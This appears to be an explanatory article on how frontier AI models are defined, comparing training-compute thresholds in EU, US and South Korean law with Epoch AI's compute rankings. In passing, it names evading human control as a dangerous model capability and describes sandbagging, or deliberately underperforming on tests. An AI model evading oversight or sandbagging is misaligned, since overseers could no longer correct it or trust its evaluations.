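# Defining a frontier AI model: fixed compute thresholds, compute rankings and leading developers

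## What a frontier model is and why the definition needs a rule

A frontier model is one of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. The term normally covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and excludes narrow systems that do one task. The group changes whenever a developer releases a better model. Researchers use the term when they measure how fast AI is growing and what it costs to build. Lawmakers use it, or a close equivalent, to identify models whose developers should have extra duties. Both need to know which models qualify, and most verbal definitions do not settle this.

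In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit funded by its member companies, loosely defines "frontier AI" as state-of-the-art general-purpose models. It applies a stricter test for membership. A model must outperform, on a range of benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum does not name the benchmarks or explain how to score a model that does better on coding but worse on mathematics. The test also admits many models when the lead changes quickly, because a new model only has to beat a year-old leader that several others have probably overtaken already. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index of language model capability for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three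 months. The Forum made the definition broad on purpose, to bring in more companies that could contribute to its work.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined frontier models by their potential danger, as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" makes the definition hard to apply. They wanted rules to apply before anyone knows what a model can do, yet they also wrote that no rigorous method exists for telling in advance whether a planned model will have such capabilities. They did not think that any broadly capable model of 2023 had them. A reader in 2023 could have argued that no model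 met the definition, or that every large model then in development did. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulation, and some of them preferred to define frontier AI as development that pushes at the frontier of capabilities, for instance by using more computing power than went into any model already deployed.

Some writers list frontier models without giving a rule for choosing them. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable of a given time and names seven, each from a different company: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. Sexton doesn't explain why the list has only one model per company, or how to decide whether an eighth company's best model or OpenAI's second-best model belongs on it.

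This vagueness does little harm in ordinary conversation, but it causes problems in law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a company that cannot tell whether a law covers its model may spend money on complying unnecessarily, or may fail to comply by accident and face a penalty. The public pays for the litigation and gets less protection.

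### Training compute as the yardstick

Most attempts at a rule start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, with 1e23 FLOP meaning 10 to the power 23. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e25 is two orders of magnitude above 1e23, or a hundred times as much.

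A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which adds up to about 1.9e20 FLOP over a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

For a language model, two numbers are enough for a fair estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, which has become the convention. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works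 back through the network to find how each parameter should change, takes about four.

OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3e23 FLOP. The paper's figure is 3.14e23, based on a slightly more exact parameter count. About 1,650 A100 chips running at their peak rate could do that much computation in a week.

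The formula ignores the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a text to one another. OpenAI estimated that attention usually made up less than 10% of the total compute for the models in its paper. Many newer models also have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. For example, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3e24 FLOP with the active count. Using the full count by mistake would give about 4e25, well above the European Union's legal line of 1e25.

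A compute estimate needs separate terms for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and developers adjust it according to how good those answers are. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each generated token, or 10 if a second, reference model also has to process the token. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning afterwards usually took about 1% as much compute.

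The definition uses training compute rather than size or test scores, partly because size alone is misleading. *ÜberWeb* puts the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B at 3.7e23 FLOP. That is more than GPT-3 used, although Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Size is also getting harder to find out. Stanford HAI, which publishes the yearly AI Index, found for 2026 that frontier labs had stopped reporting parameter counts, whereas outsiders can still estimate training compute independently.

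Test scores are available only once a model exists, but developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. Heim and Koessler point out that a leading model often needs tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so companies budget the compute carefully. A regulator can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as securing the model against theft.

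Compute matters to the definition because it is related to what models can do. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is the error in predicting the next token. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, and some of the trends they studied spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. On their fitted curve, ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cuts the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss have also tended to do better on practical tasks. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that better algorithms may make it possible to build high-risk systems with less compute than people once believed.

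### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database is the main public source for these numbers. It began with 123 milestone systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) to study how training compute had grown. They chose compute because it was easier to quantify than data and algorithms, the other two drivers of progress in the field. By June 2026 the database held more than 3,500 models.

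Only some of these count as "notable", the label that most research on trends relies on. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, a model needs to meet just one of several criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark
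- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

A model can therefore be notable without being near the frontier in compute. Epoch applies a separate "frontier" flag to models that ranked near the top by training compute when they came out. The Epoch AI database page defines the frontier as the top ten, while Epoch AI's *Records* page, a guide to the database's fields, defines it as the top five. The database page also still gives 1,000 citations as the threshold for notability.

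Developers often do not disclose training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it using the methods described on its *Estimation* page. When the parameters and the data are public, Epoch prefers to count operations, as in the formula above. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. Both methods work for Meta's Llama 2 70B. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4e23 FLOP. Meta also reported about 1.7 million chip-hours on A100s, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The two figures differ by less than a tenth, which is about as close as such estimates get.

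When neither method is possible, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then finds the amount of compute that would explain the undisclosed model's scores. These estimates cannot be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption, and Epoch advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

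Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they may be. A "confident" estimate should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. The estimate for GPT-4 is graded speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. If a speculative estimate is 1e25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3e23 to 3e26, so nobody could tell whether the model had crossed the 1e25 threshold in European law or the 1e26 threshold in California and New York.

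Epoch's database also has gaps. In a recent copy, only 38% of entries (1,429 of 3,731) had a figure for training compute, and 6% had one for cost. Epoch adds prominent models within days or weeks, but less prominent ones may take months, and its coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is likely worse than that of language and vision. Models that their developers never announce do not appear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the notable models, warns that the set is selected manually and is not a census.

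### Measuring and regulating

A definition of "frontier" may be needed either to select a sample of models for measuring trends or to decide who has legal duties. These two uses have quite different requirements.

Research on compute trends can tolerate imprecise estimates and definitions. Sevilla and colleagues studied systems from 1952 to 2022 whose training compute ranged from about 3e4 to 8e23 FLOP. Across those some 19 orders of magnitude, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three barely changes the trend line. They also acknowledged that they picked their group of "large-scale" models by intuition and worked out a statistical justification afterwards. This is acceptable in research because anyone who disagrees can use the public data to group the models differently. Researchers do, however, need a comparable set of models in every period.

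A legislature that relied on intuition to choose which companies to regulate, and justified the choice later, would struggle to defend it in court. Drawing on earlier legal work, Anderljung and colleagues say a legal definition should be precise, understandable to non-experts, workable with little effort and able to accommodate technical progress. It should also cover dangerous models without including harmless ones. They add that a developer should be able to tell before training a model whether the duties will apply.

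A rule can do well on one of these lists and badly on the other. For example, a developer can check its own plans against a threshold of 1e26 FLOP without knowing anything about its rivals, which is a large advantage in law. But Epoch AI noted in its work on model counts that the first model in its data to cross this threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. A researcher who defined the frontier by this threshold would have no frontier models before 2025 and no trend to measure.

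Unlike a fixed threshold, a ranking's bar rises with the field, so the ten largest models to date make a reasonable sample in almost any year. But a company would need its rivals' compute figures to know whether its next model would rank in the top ten, and rivals often keep those figures secret. Epoch may know them only to within a factor of 31. Moving the cut-off from ten to five, or the citation bar from 1,000 to 5,000, is a nuisance for researchers, but in a statute, changing the cut-off would change who has to comply.

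*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch's data on notable models, more than 450 of which have compute estimates, to forecast how many future models will exceed various compute thresholds, including those in law. This is probably the best data available for the purpose. But a legal threshold in FLOP applies even to models that nobody cites or uses, so a forecast based only on notable models may be too low.

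Three kinds of rule could serve these purposes. A fixed threshold counts a model as frontier if its training took more than a set amount of compute, such as 1e23, 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP. A compute ranking counts a model if it was among the N largest by training compute on its release date. The ranking can cover all models so far (a running top-N rule) or only those from a set period, such as the past year (a windowed ranking). A developer-leader rule counts the leading model of each major developer, usually one per developer per year.

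## Fixed compute thresholds

A fixed threshold stays at the same amount of compute until somebody changes the rule. The European Union, South Korea and three American states now have compute thresholds in law. Defenders of these thresholds claim that compute is a good way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Most of them do not believe that a number of FLOP separates dangerous models from safe ones.

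### The case for a fixed line

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that a legislature has to decide which risks it wants to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, where to set the threshold, and what developers above it must do. They proposed training compute as the measurable feature because the alternatives are harder to use.

Compute, a count of operations, is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. An alternative is to test the model's abilities, which are more closely related to danger. But thorough tests take a lot of work, a small change in a prompt's wording can change the result, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. Proving that a model lacks an ability is even harder.

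Compute thresholds are also difficult to cheat. A company can deliberately make a model do badly on a test while the model keeps all its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. But to stay under a compute threshold, the company has to train with less compute, which produces a weaker model if its methods stay the same. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article by Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, largely agrees but warns that companies might find creative ways to count their compute. As one remedy, it discusses monitoring compute use below the threshold as well, to catch developers who split up or outsource their training.

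Outsiders can also check a developer's compute figure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could compare the figure with the bills without seeing the model or its data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also excludes universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 1e25 run costs about $7 million and a 1e26 run about $70 million, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic.

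A moving threshold would share all of these advantages of compute, but a company's rivals can't move a fixed one. Heim and Koessler describe a dynamic alternative, in which the threshold is always one order of magnitude below the largest training run so far. If the largest run is 1e26, the threshold is 1e25, so a developer planning a run of 2e25 is covered and spends money on security and testing. If a rival then completes a run of 5e26, the threshold rises to 5e25 and the developer no longer has those duties. With a fixed threshold, the developer would know from the first day of planning whether the model will be covered at release.

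Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the compute threshold only as an "initial filter". Because compute is a crude measure of risk, crossing the threshold should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results, which are a better indicator of risk, should then determine whether the developer needs more demanding safeguards. They allow a few precautions to start at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

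Other fields also use fixed thresholds to decide what needs closer examination. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

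### 1e23: large-scale and general-purpose models

The lowest threshold in common use is 1e23 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classifies a model as "large-scale" if its training took more than that. Epoch calls this a static threshold and keeps it separate from its "frontier" flag, which depends on rank.

The European Commission also uses 1e23 FLOP to decide what counts as a general-purpose AI model. The EU AI Act requires providers of these models to document them, disclose certain information and have a copyright policy, but it defines the category only in words. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, added the number. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the "indicative criterion" is that a model's training compute exceeds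 1e23 FLOP and that it can generate language, or images or video from text. The second condition matters because a large model that only plays chess, for example, could exceed the compute threshold without being general-purpose.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that an earlier working paper suggested a threshold of 1e22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. Some small models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, exceed even the higher threshold.

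In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order used 1e23 differently, applying it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many developers can build them, and their performance depends more on data quality.

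### 1e25: systemic risk in the European Union

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The Act classes a model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, which places much heavier duties on its provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

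The compute threshold is only a stand-in for a definition based on capability. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A provider whose model is over the threshold can therefore try to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2) by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of its users.

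Because of these two exceptions, the European rule comes closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Their one reservation was that the duty to mitigate risks may go further than a compute figure can justify, unless the codes of practice under the Act tie the required measures to test results.

### 1e26: from a US order to state law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the highest threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 1e26 operations. Companies had to tell the federal government about their plans to train such models, report how they protected the model weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order described the figure as a starting point and required the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office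 in January 2025.

The number and even the wording survived in state law. California's SB 53, as published by CounselStack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than" 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. It puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The same phrase appears in the bill that amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), and in the amendment to SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly.

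| Rule | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 1e26 (1e23 for mainly biological data) | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 1e26 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 1e26, plus other conditions | In effect since 22 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 1e26 | Signed 27 March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
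| Illinois SB 315 | More than 1e26 | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois dates, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms when the Korean rules began.

South Korea's rule is narrower than the American ones because it requires more than compute. The science ministry set the compute threshold for "high-performance AI" at a cumulative total of at least 1e26 FLOP, as Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) reports, and it had the American figure in mind. The system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a level of risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* stresses that a system must meet every condition,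 though it gives the threshold in operations per second, evidently by mistake, since the rule concerns a cumulative total. Critics think the rule covers hardly anyone. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* treats the 1e26 figure as one of several choices that limited the law to as few companies as possible.

The draft federal Great American AI Act largely follows the state definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal order creating a voluntary scheme for frontier models contains no compute figure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

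### What New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as one that used more than 1e26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million, priced at average published US cloud rates at the start of training. It also counted models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amendments of March 2026 removed the $100 million floor and the distillation clause.

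The officials who explained the changes discussed the bill as a whole rather than these two clauses. In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53. Legislators won back several stricter provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but the definition of a frontier model still followed California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) presents both deletions as part of the alignment with California. The clauses seem to have been removed simply because California's law did not have them.

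A shared definition helps companies that operate in both states. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. Deleting the cost floor means the law can cover more models, since a training run over 1e26 now counts regardless of its cost. Deleting the distillation clause has the opposite effect, because a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 1e26.

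The cost floor would also have raised New York's threshold as computing got cheaper. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million bought about 1.4e26 operations. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the floor would correspond to almost 3e26 operations after two years and more than 5e26 after four, with no new legislation. At higher cloud prices, the floor would have begun to raise the threshold later. California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 had the same $100 million floor, and Pistillo and colleagues cite it as an example of how to keep a law properly scoped as computing gets cheaper. The amended RAISE Act has no such mechanism in its definition.

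### How fixed lines go out of date

In 2017, only two models had been trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In 2020, that threshold was still close to the largest training runs: GPT-3, the largest model of that year, used about three times as much compute. By the time the article appeared, more than 200 models had passed it. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 1e26 FLOP, a run of 1e23 costs about $70,000, which many university groups could afford. A threshold of 1e23 could reasonably have defined the frontier in 2020, but five years later it was far too low for that purpose, though it still works for identifying general-purpose models.

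The 1e25 line also came to cover many more models within a single legislative cycle. Epoch AI identifies GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above it. When the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, only one developer, Inflection, had officially reported a model over the line, though outsiders estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others had also passed it. When the extra duties came into force in August 2025, Epoch knew of more than 30.

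When Biden signed the order in October 2023, its threshold of 1e26 operations was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. No released model is known to have passed it before Grok-3 did in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. As far as is known, the order therefore never covered a released model, although companies also had to report training runs they were planning.

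In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed models of 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP at the frontier and models of 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP above it. They wrote that a regulator who chose a threshold of 1e26 at that time should do so because it believed no existing model had worrying capabilities. California, New York and Illinois all enacted the 1e26 threshold after Grok-3 had crossed it, so a threshold that had once covered only future models now applied to models already in use.

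Updating a fixed threshold is difficult because two trends push it in opposite directions. Epoch found that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, or about 85 over three years. At that rate, a threshold of 1e26 set in October 2023 would have to rise to almost 1e28 by October 2026 to keep the same position relative to the largest models. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that this progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall to about 6e24.

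If both rates held, these two sensible updates would differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Which one is right depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models of the day or models with a certain level of ability. The European definition of high-impact capabilities refers to "the most advanced" models, and Heim and Koessler infer that the EU's threshold should move with the frontier. The stated reason for the American state laws is the risk of mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a larger one, which is a reason to lower the threshold, or at least not to raise it. But defences may improve, and tests may show that models of a given size are harmless. Heim and Koessler count both as reasons to raise it.

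### Do the numbers have a technical basis?

Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the definitions in current law have "no strong technical basis". The history of the 1e26 threshold supports this. The White House chose a round number that no model on the market had reached, and other governments adopted it. Researchers have sometimes found that a particular ability improves suddenly at a certain scale. Pistillo and colleagues recount that models in the GPT-3 family could barely do arithmetic until about 2e22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. But they do not offer a similar finding for dangerous abilities at 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP, and Heim and Koessler write that the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute is highly uncertain.

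Maldonado also describes ways to build a capable model without a large training run. A developer can distil a bigger model, or prune it by removing parts that contribute little. Newer reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Two models with identical abilities may then face different rules. Some developers pay for risk assessments and audits that their models do not need, while riskier models are not covered.

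Defenders of fixed thresholds reply that a threshold only has to be roughly right. At Epoch's growth rate, doubling it delays the date at which the largest models cross it by less than six months, so the exact number matters less than it seems. Regulators can also set the threshold low to leave a margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about an order of magnitude, because fine-tuning and other changes after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

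Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a capability-based definition that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop and update. This would be closer to what the laws are about. But someone would still have to decide which of the thousands of existing models must be tested, before anyone knows the results. Compute is the leading candidate for a filter that is easy to apply.

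This defence works well for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, as long as the duties are light. Under New York's law, a developer with a frontier model but modest revenue has to publish a short report on the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties place little burden on the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold. The defence weakens as the duties get heavier. By Heim and Koessler's own reasoning, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold or a better measure of risk. Illinois, however, kept the 1e26 definition and added a mandatory independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

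The reply is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, since a filter can't trigger closer scrutiny of a model it has let through. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models. California and New York define frontier models by compute alone, so their definitions exclude a distilled model with the abilities of a frontier model if its own training used under 1e26 operations. New York's original clause on distilled models would have covered some of these cases.

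## Ranking models by training compute

A ranking defines frontier models by how their training compute compares with that of other models, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold. Several of the main studies of growth at the frontier have used a ranking or something close to it.

### The running top-N rule

The rule works through a list of models one at a time:

1. Sort the models by release date.
2. Take the next model and count the earlier models that used more training compute.
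3. If there are fewer than N of them, mark the model as frontier.
4. Repeat until the list ends.

Once a model qualifies as a frontier model, it keeps that status. GPT-3 remains a frontier model of 2020, although many later models have used far more compute. To qualify, a new model must use more training compute than the Nth-largest model so far, and this threshold can rise but never fall.

The table applies the rule, with N = 3, to ten hypothetical models. The last column ranks each model only against those released in the 12 months before it.

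| Model | Released | Compute (1e24 FLOP) | Rank among all models so far | Rank within the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2022 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | March 2022 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | June 2022 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | September 2022 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| E | November 2022 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| F | February 2023 | 3 | 4 (not frontier) | 4 (not frontier) |
| G | May 2023 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| H | October 2023 | 4 | 5 (not frontier) | 3 |
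| I | January 2024 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| J | July 2024 | 8 | 4 (not frontier) | 2 |

Under the running rule, F, H and J do not qualify and the other seven models do. F fails because B, D and E were all larger. C is the smallest model on the list but qualifies because only two models came before it. The first N models on any list qualify automatically, so a researcher should start the list well before the period of interest.

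The top-ten rule gets more selective as the list of models grows. If training compute had no upward trend and models of different sizes arrived in random order, the hundredth model would have a 10% chance of making the running top ten, and the thousandth would have a 1% chance. In practice, more models qualify because the largest training runs keep growing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) started with 276 notable models that had compute estimates and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 45 made the running top ten, or about one in six. In its full database, Epoch AI flags 138 models under a stricter top-five rule, roughly a tenth of the models with a compute figure.

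The rule depends on the order in which models were released. When Epoch AI knows only the month of a release, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A model near the cut-off could lose its place if a larger model from the same month is wrongly dated before it.

### Adding a time window

The one-year window changes the status of two models, H and J. H used less compute than B, which came out 19 months earlier, but by October 2023 both B and D had dropped out of the comparison. With the same N, a window that looks back from the release date can add models to the frontier group but not remove them, because it only removes competitors.

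The case for a window is that "frontier" means advanced for its time, and a running ranking can give old models too much weight. For example, Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis showing that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from DeepMind released in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero therefore still ranked high against language models in the running ranking almost three years after its release. A one-year window would have dropped it in late 2018.

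However, with a window, the compute needed to qualify can fall. In the invented list, F needed more than 5e24 FLOP to qualify in February 2023, but H needed only 3e24 in October. By July 2024 the window contained just two other models, so J would have qualified with any amount of training compute. A short window will admit models that nobody would call advanced unless many models are released within it or N is small.

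A researcher can also rank each calendar year's models by training compute and take the top N. This gives a sample of the same size every year, which is convenient for measuring trends. But the ranking isn't final until the year ends, and a model that led in January may have dropped out of the top N by December.

### Related rules

Before adopting the running top ten, Epoch's researchers used a statistical rule. For each system, Sevilla and colleagues took the logarithm of its training compute and compared it with the systems published within two years of it:

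Z = (log compute of the system − average log compute) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the systems spread around the average. A system counted as "large-scale" if Z was at least 0.76. Sevilla and colleagues set this cut-off to match the group they had already chosen by intuition. If log compute followed a bell curve, the rule would select about the top 22% of systems. In their data, it selected 19 of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, or 24%.

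This bar depends on the small models as well as the large ones. Suppose the average system in a window used 1e21 FLOP and the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude. The bar is then 1.14 orders of magnitude above the average, at about 1.4e22 FLOP. If adding small models to the database lowers the average by half an order of magnitude and the spread stays the same, the bar drops to about 4.4e21 FLOP. A system that used 1e22 FLOP then counts as large-scale, even though the large models haven't changed.

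A quantile rule has the same weakness. It selects a fixed share of models, such as the top 10% by compute in each year. If a database has 100 models from one year, the rule selects 10. If a literature review then finds another 100 small models from that year, it selects 20.

Another approach is to draw a trend line through the compute of all models over time and keep the models furthest above it. Cottier and colleagues tried this, keeping the top 20%, but found that it set an artificially flat lower limit for inclusion and left out many earlier models.

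Some rules compare each model with the largest one so far. The strictest counts only models that set a new record, which is the same as the running rule with N = 1. Sevilla and colleagues found 26 such systems between 1952 and 2022, excluding two versions of AlphaGo. They advise against drawing trends from record-setters because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a looser test. To find out whether growth in the largest training runs was slowing, Lohn kept every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. All ten models in the invented list would pass. But if D had used 2e26 FLOP instead of 2e25, the threshold would have risen to 2e25, and E, F, H, I and J would have failed. The running top three would have stayed the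 same, because D was already the largest model when it came out and a ranking doesn't depend on how far ahead the largest model is.

A frontier-connected threshold applies the same idea to regulation. It is a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date, as in the dynamic threshold that Heim and Koessler described. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* outlines how a regulator could apply it in three-month periods. At the start of each period, the regulator would identify the existing model with the most training compute. Any model trained during the period would face extra reporting or transparency requirements if its compute was within one order of magnitude of that model's or exceeded it. The paper also covers thresholds 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest run, or about a third and a thirtieth of its compute.

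Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2e25 FLOP and that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used 5e25. A regulator that set its reporting threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would have set it at 2e24 FLOP after GPT-4 and raised it to 5e24 at the start of 2024. A developer that trained a model with 3e24 FLOP in late 2023 would have had to report it, but not if it had waited until January.

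Unlike a ranking, this threshold can cover any number of models. If 20 companies train models of about the same size, it covers all 20, whereas a top-ten rule would leave some of them out. If one company trains a model more than ten times as large as any other, that company may be the only one covered for a while. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models covered each year would stay fairly stable, which could help a regulator plan its staffing.

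### Why Epoch AI chose the top ten

Cottier and colleagues compared the running top ten with several other ways of selecting frontier models for their study of training costs. Most gave similar results, but selecting models by their distance from the trend line produced a flatter cost trend. They preferred the top ten mainly because it depends less on which models Epoch's database contains. Adding more small models shifts a quantile or a trend line, but the top ten is affected only if a model near the frontier is missing or has the wrong compute figure.

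This is a strong argument because Epoch covers small models much less completely than large ones. A rule that ignores small models avoids the worst part of the data.

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán gave similar reasons in a 2024 article for Epoch AI, which replaced the 0.76 rule with the running top ten. They found the new rule simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what they intuitively meant by a frontier model. The choice had consequences, because the top ten showed noticeably faster growth than the old rule did on the same data. They also considered Lohn's rule more sensitive to outliers than their own. (They describe it as covering models within 10% of the record, which would be far stricter than Lohn's actual cut-off of 10% of the record.)

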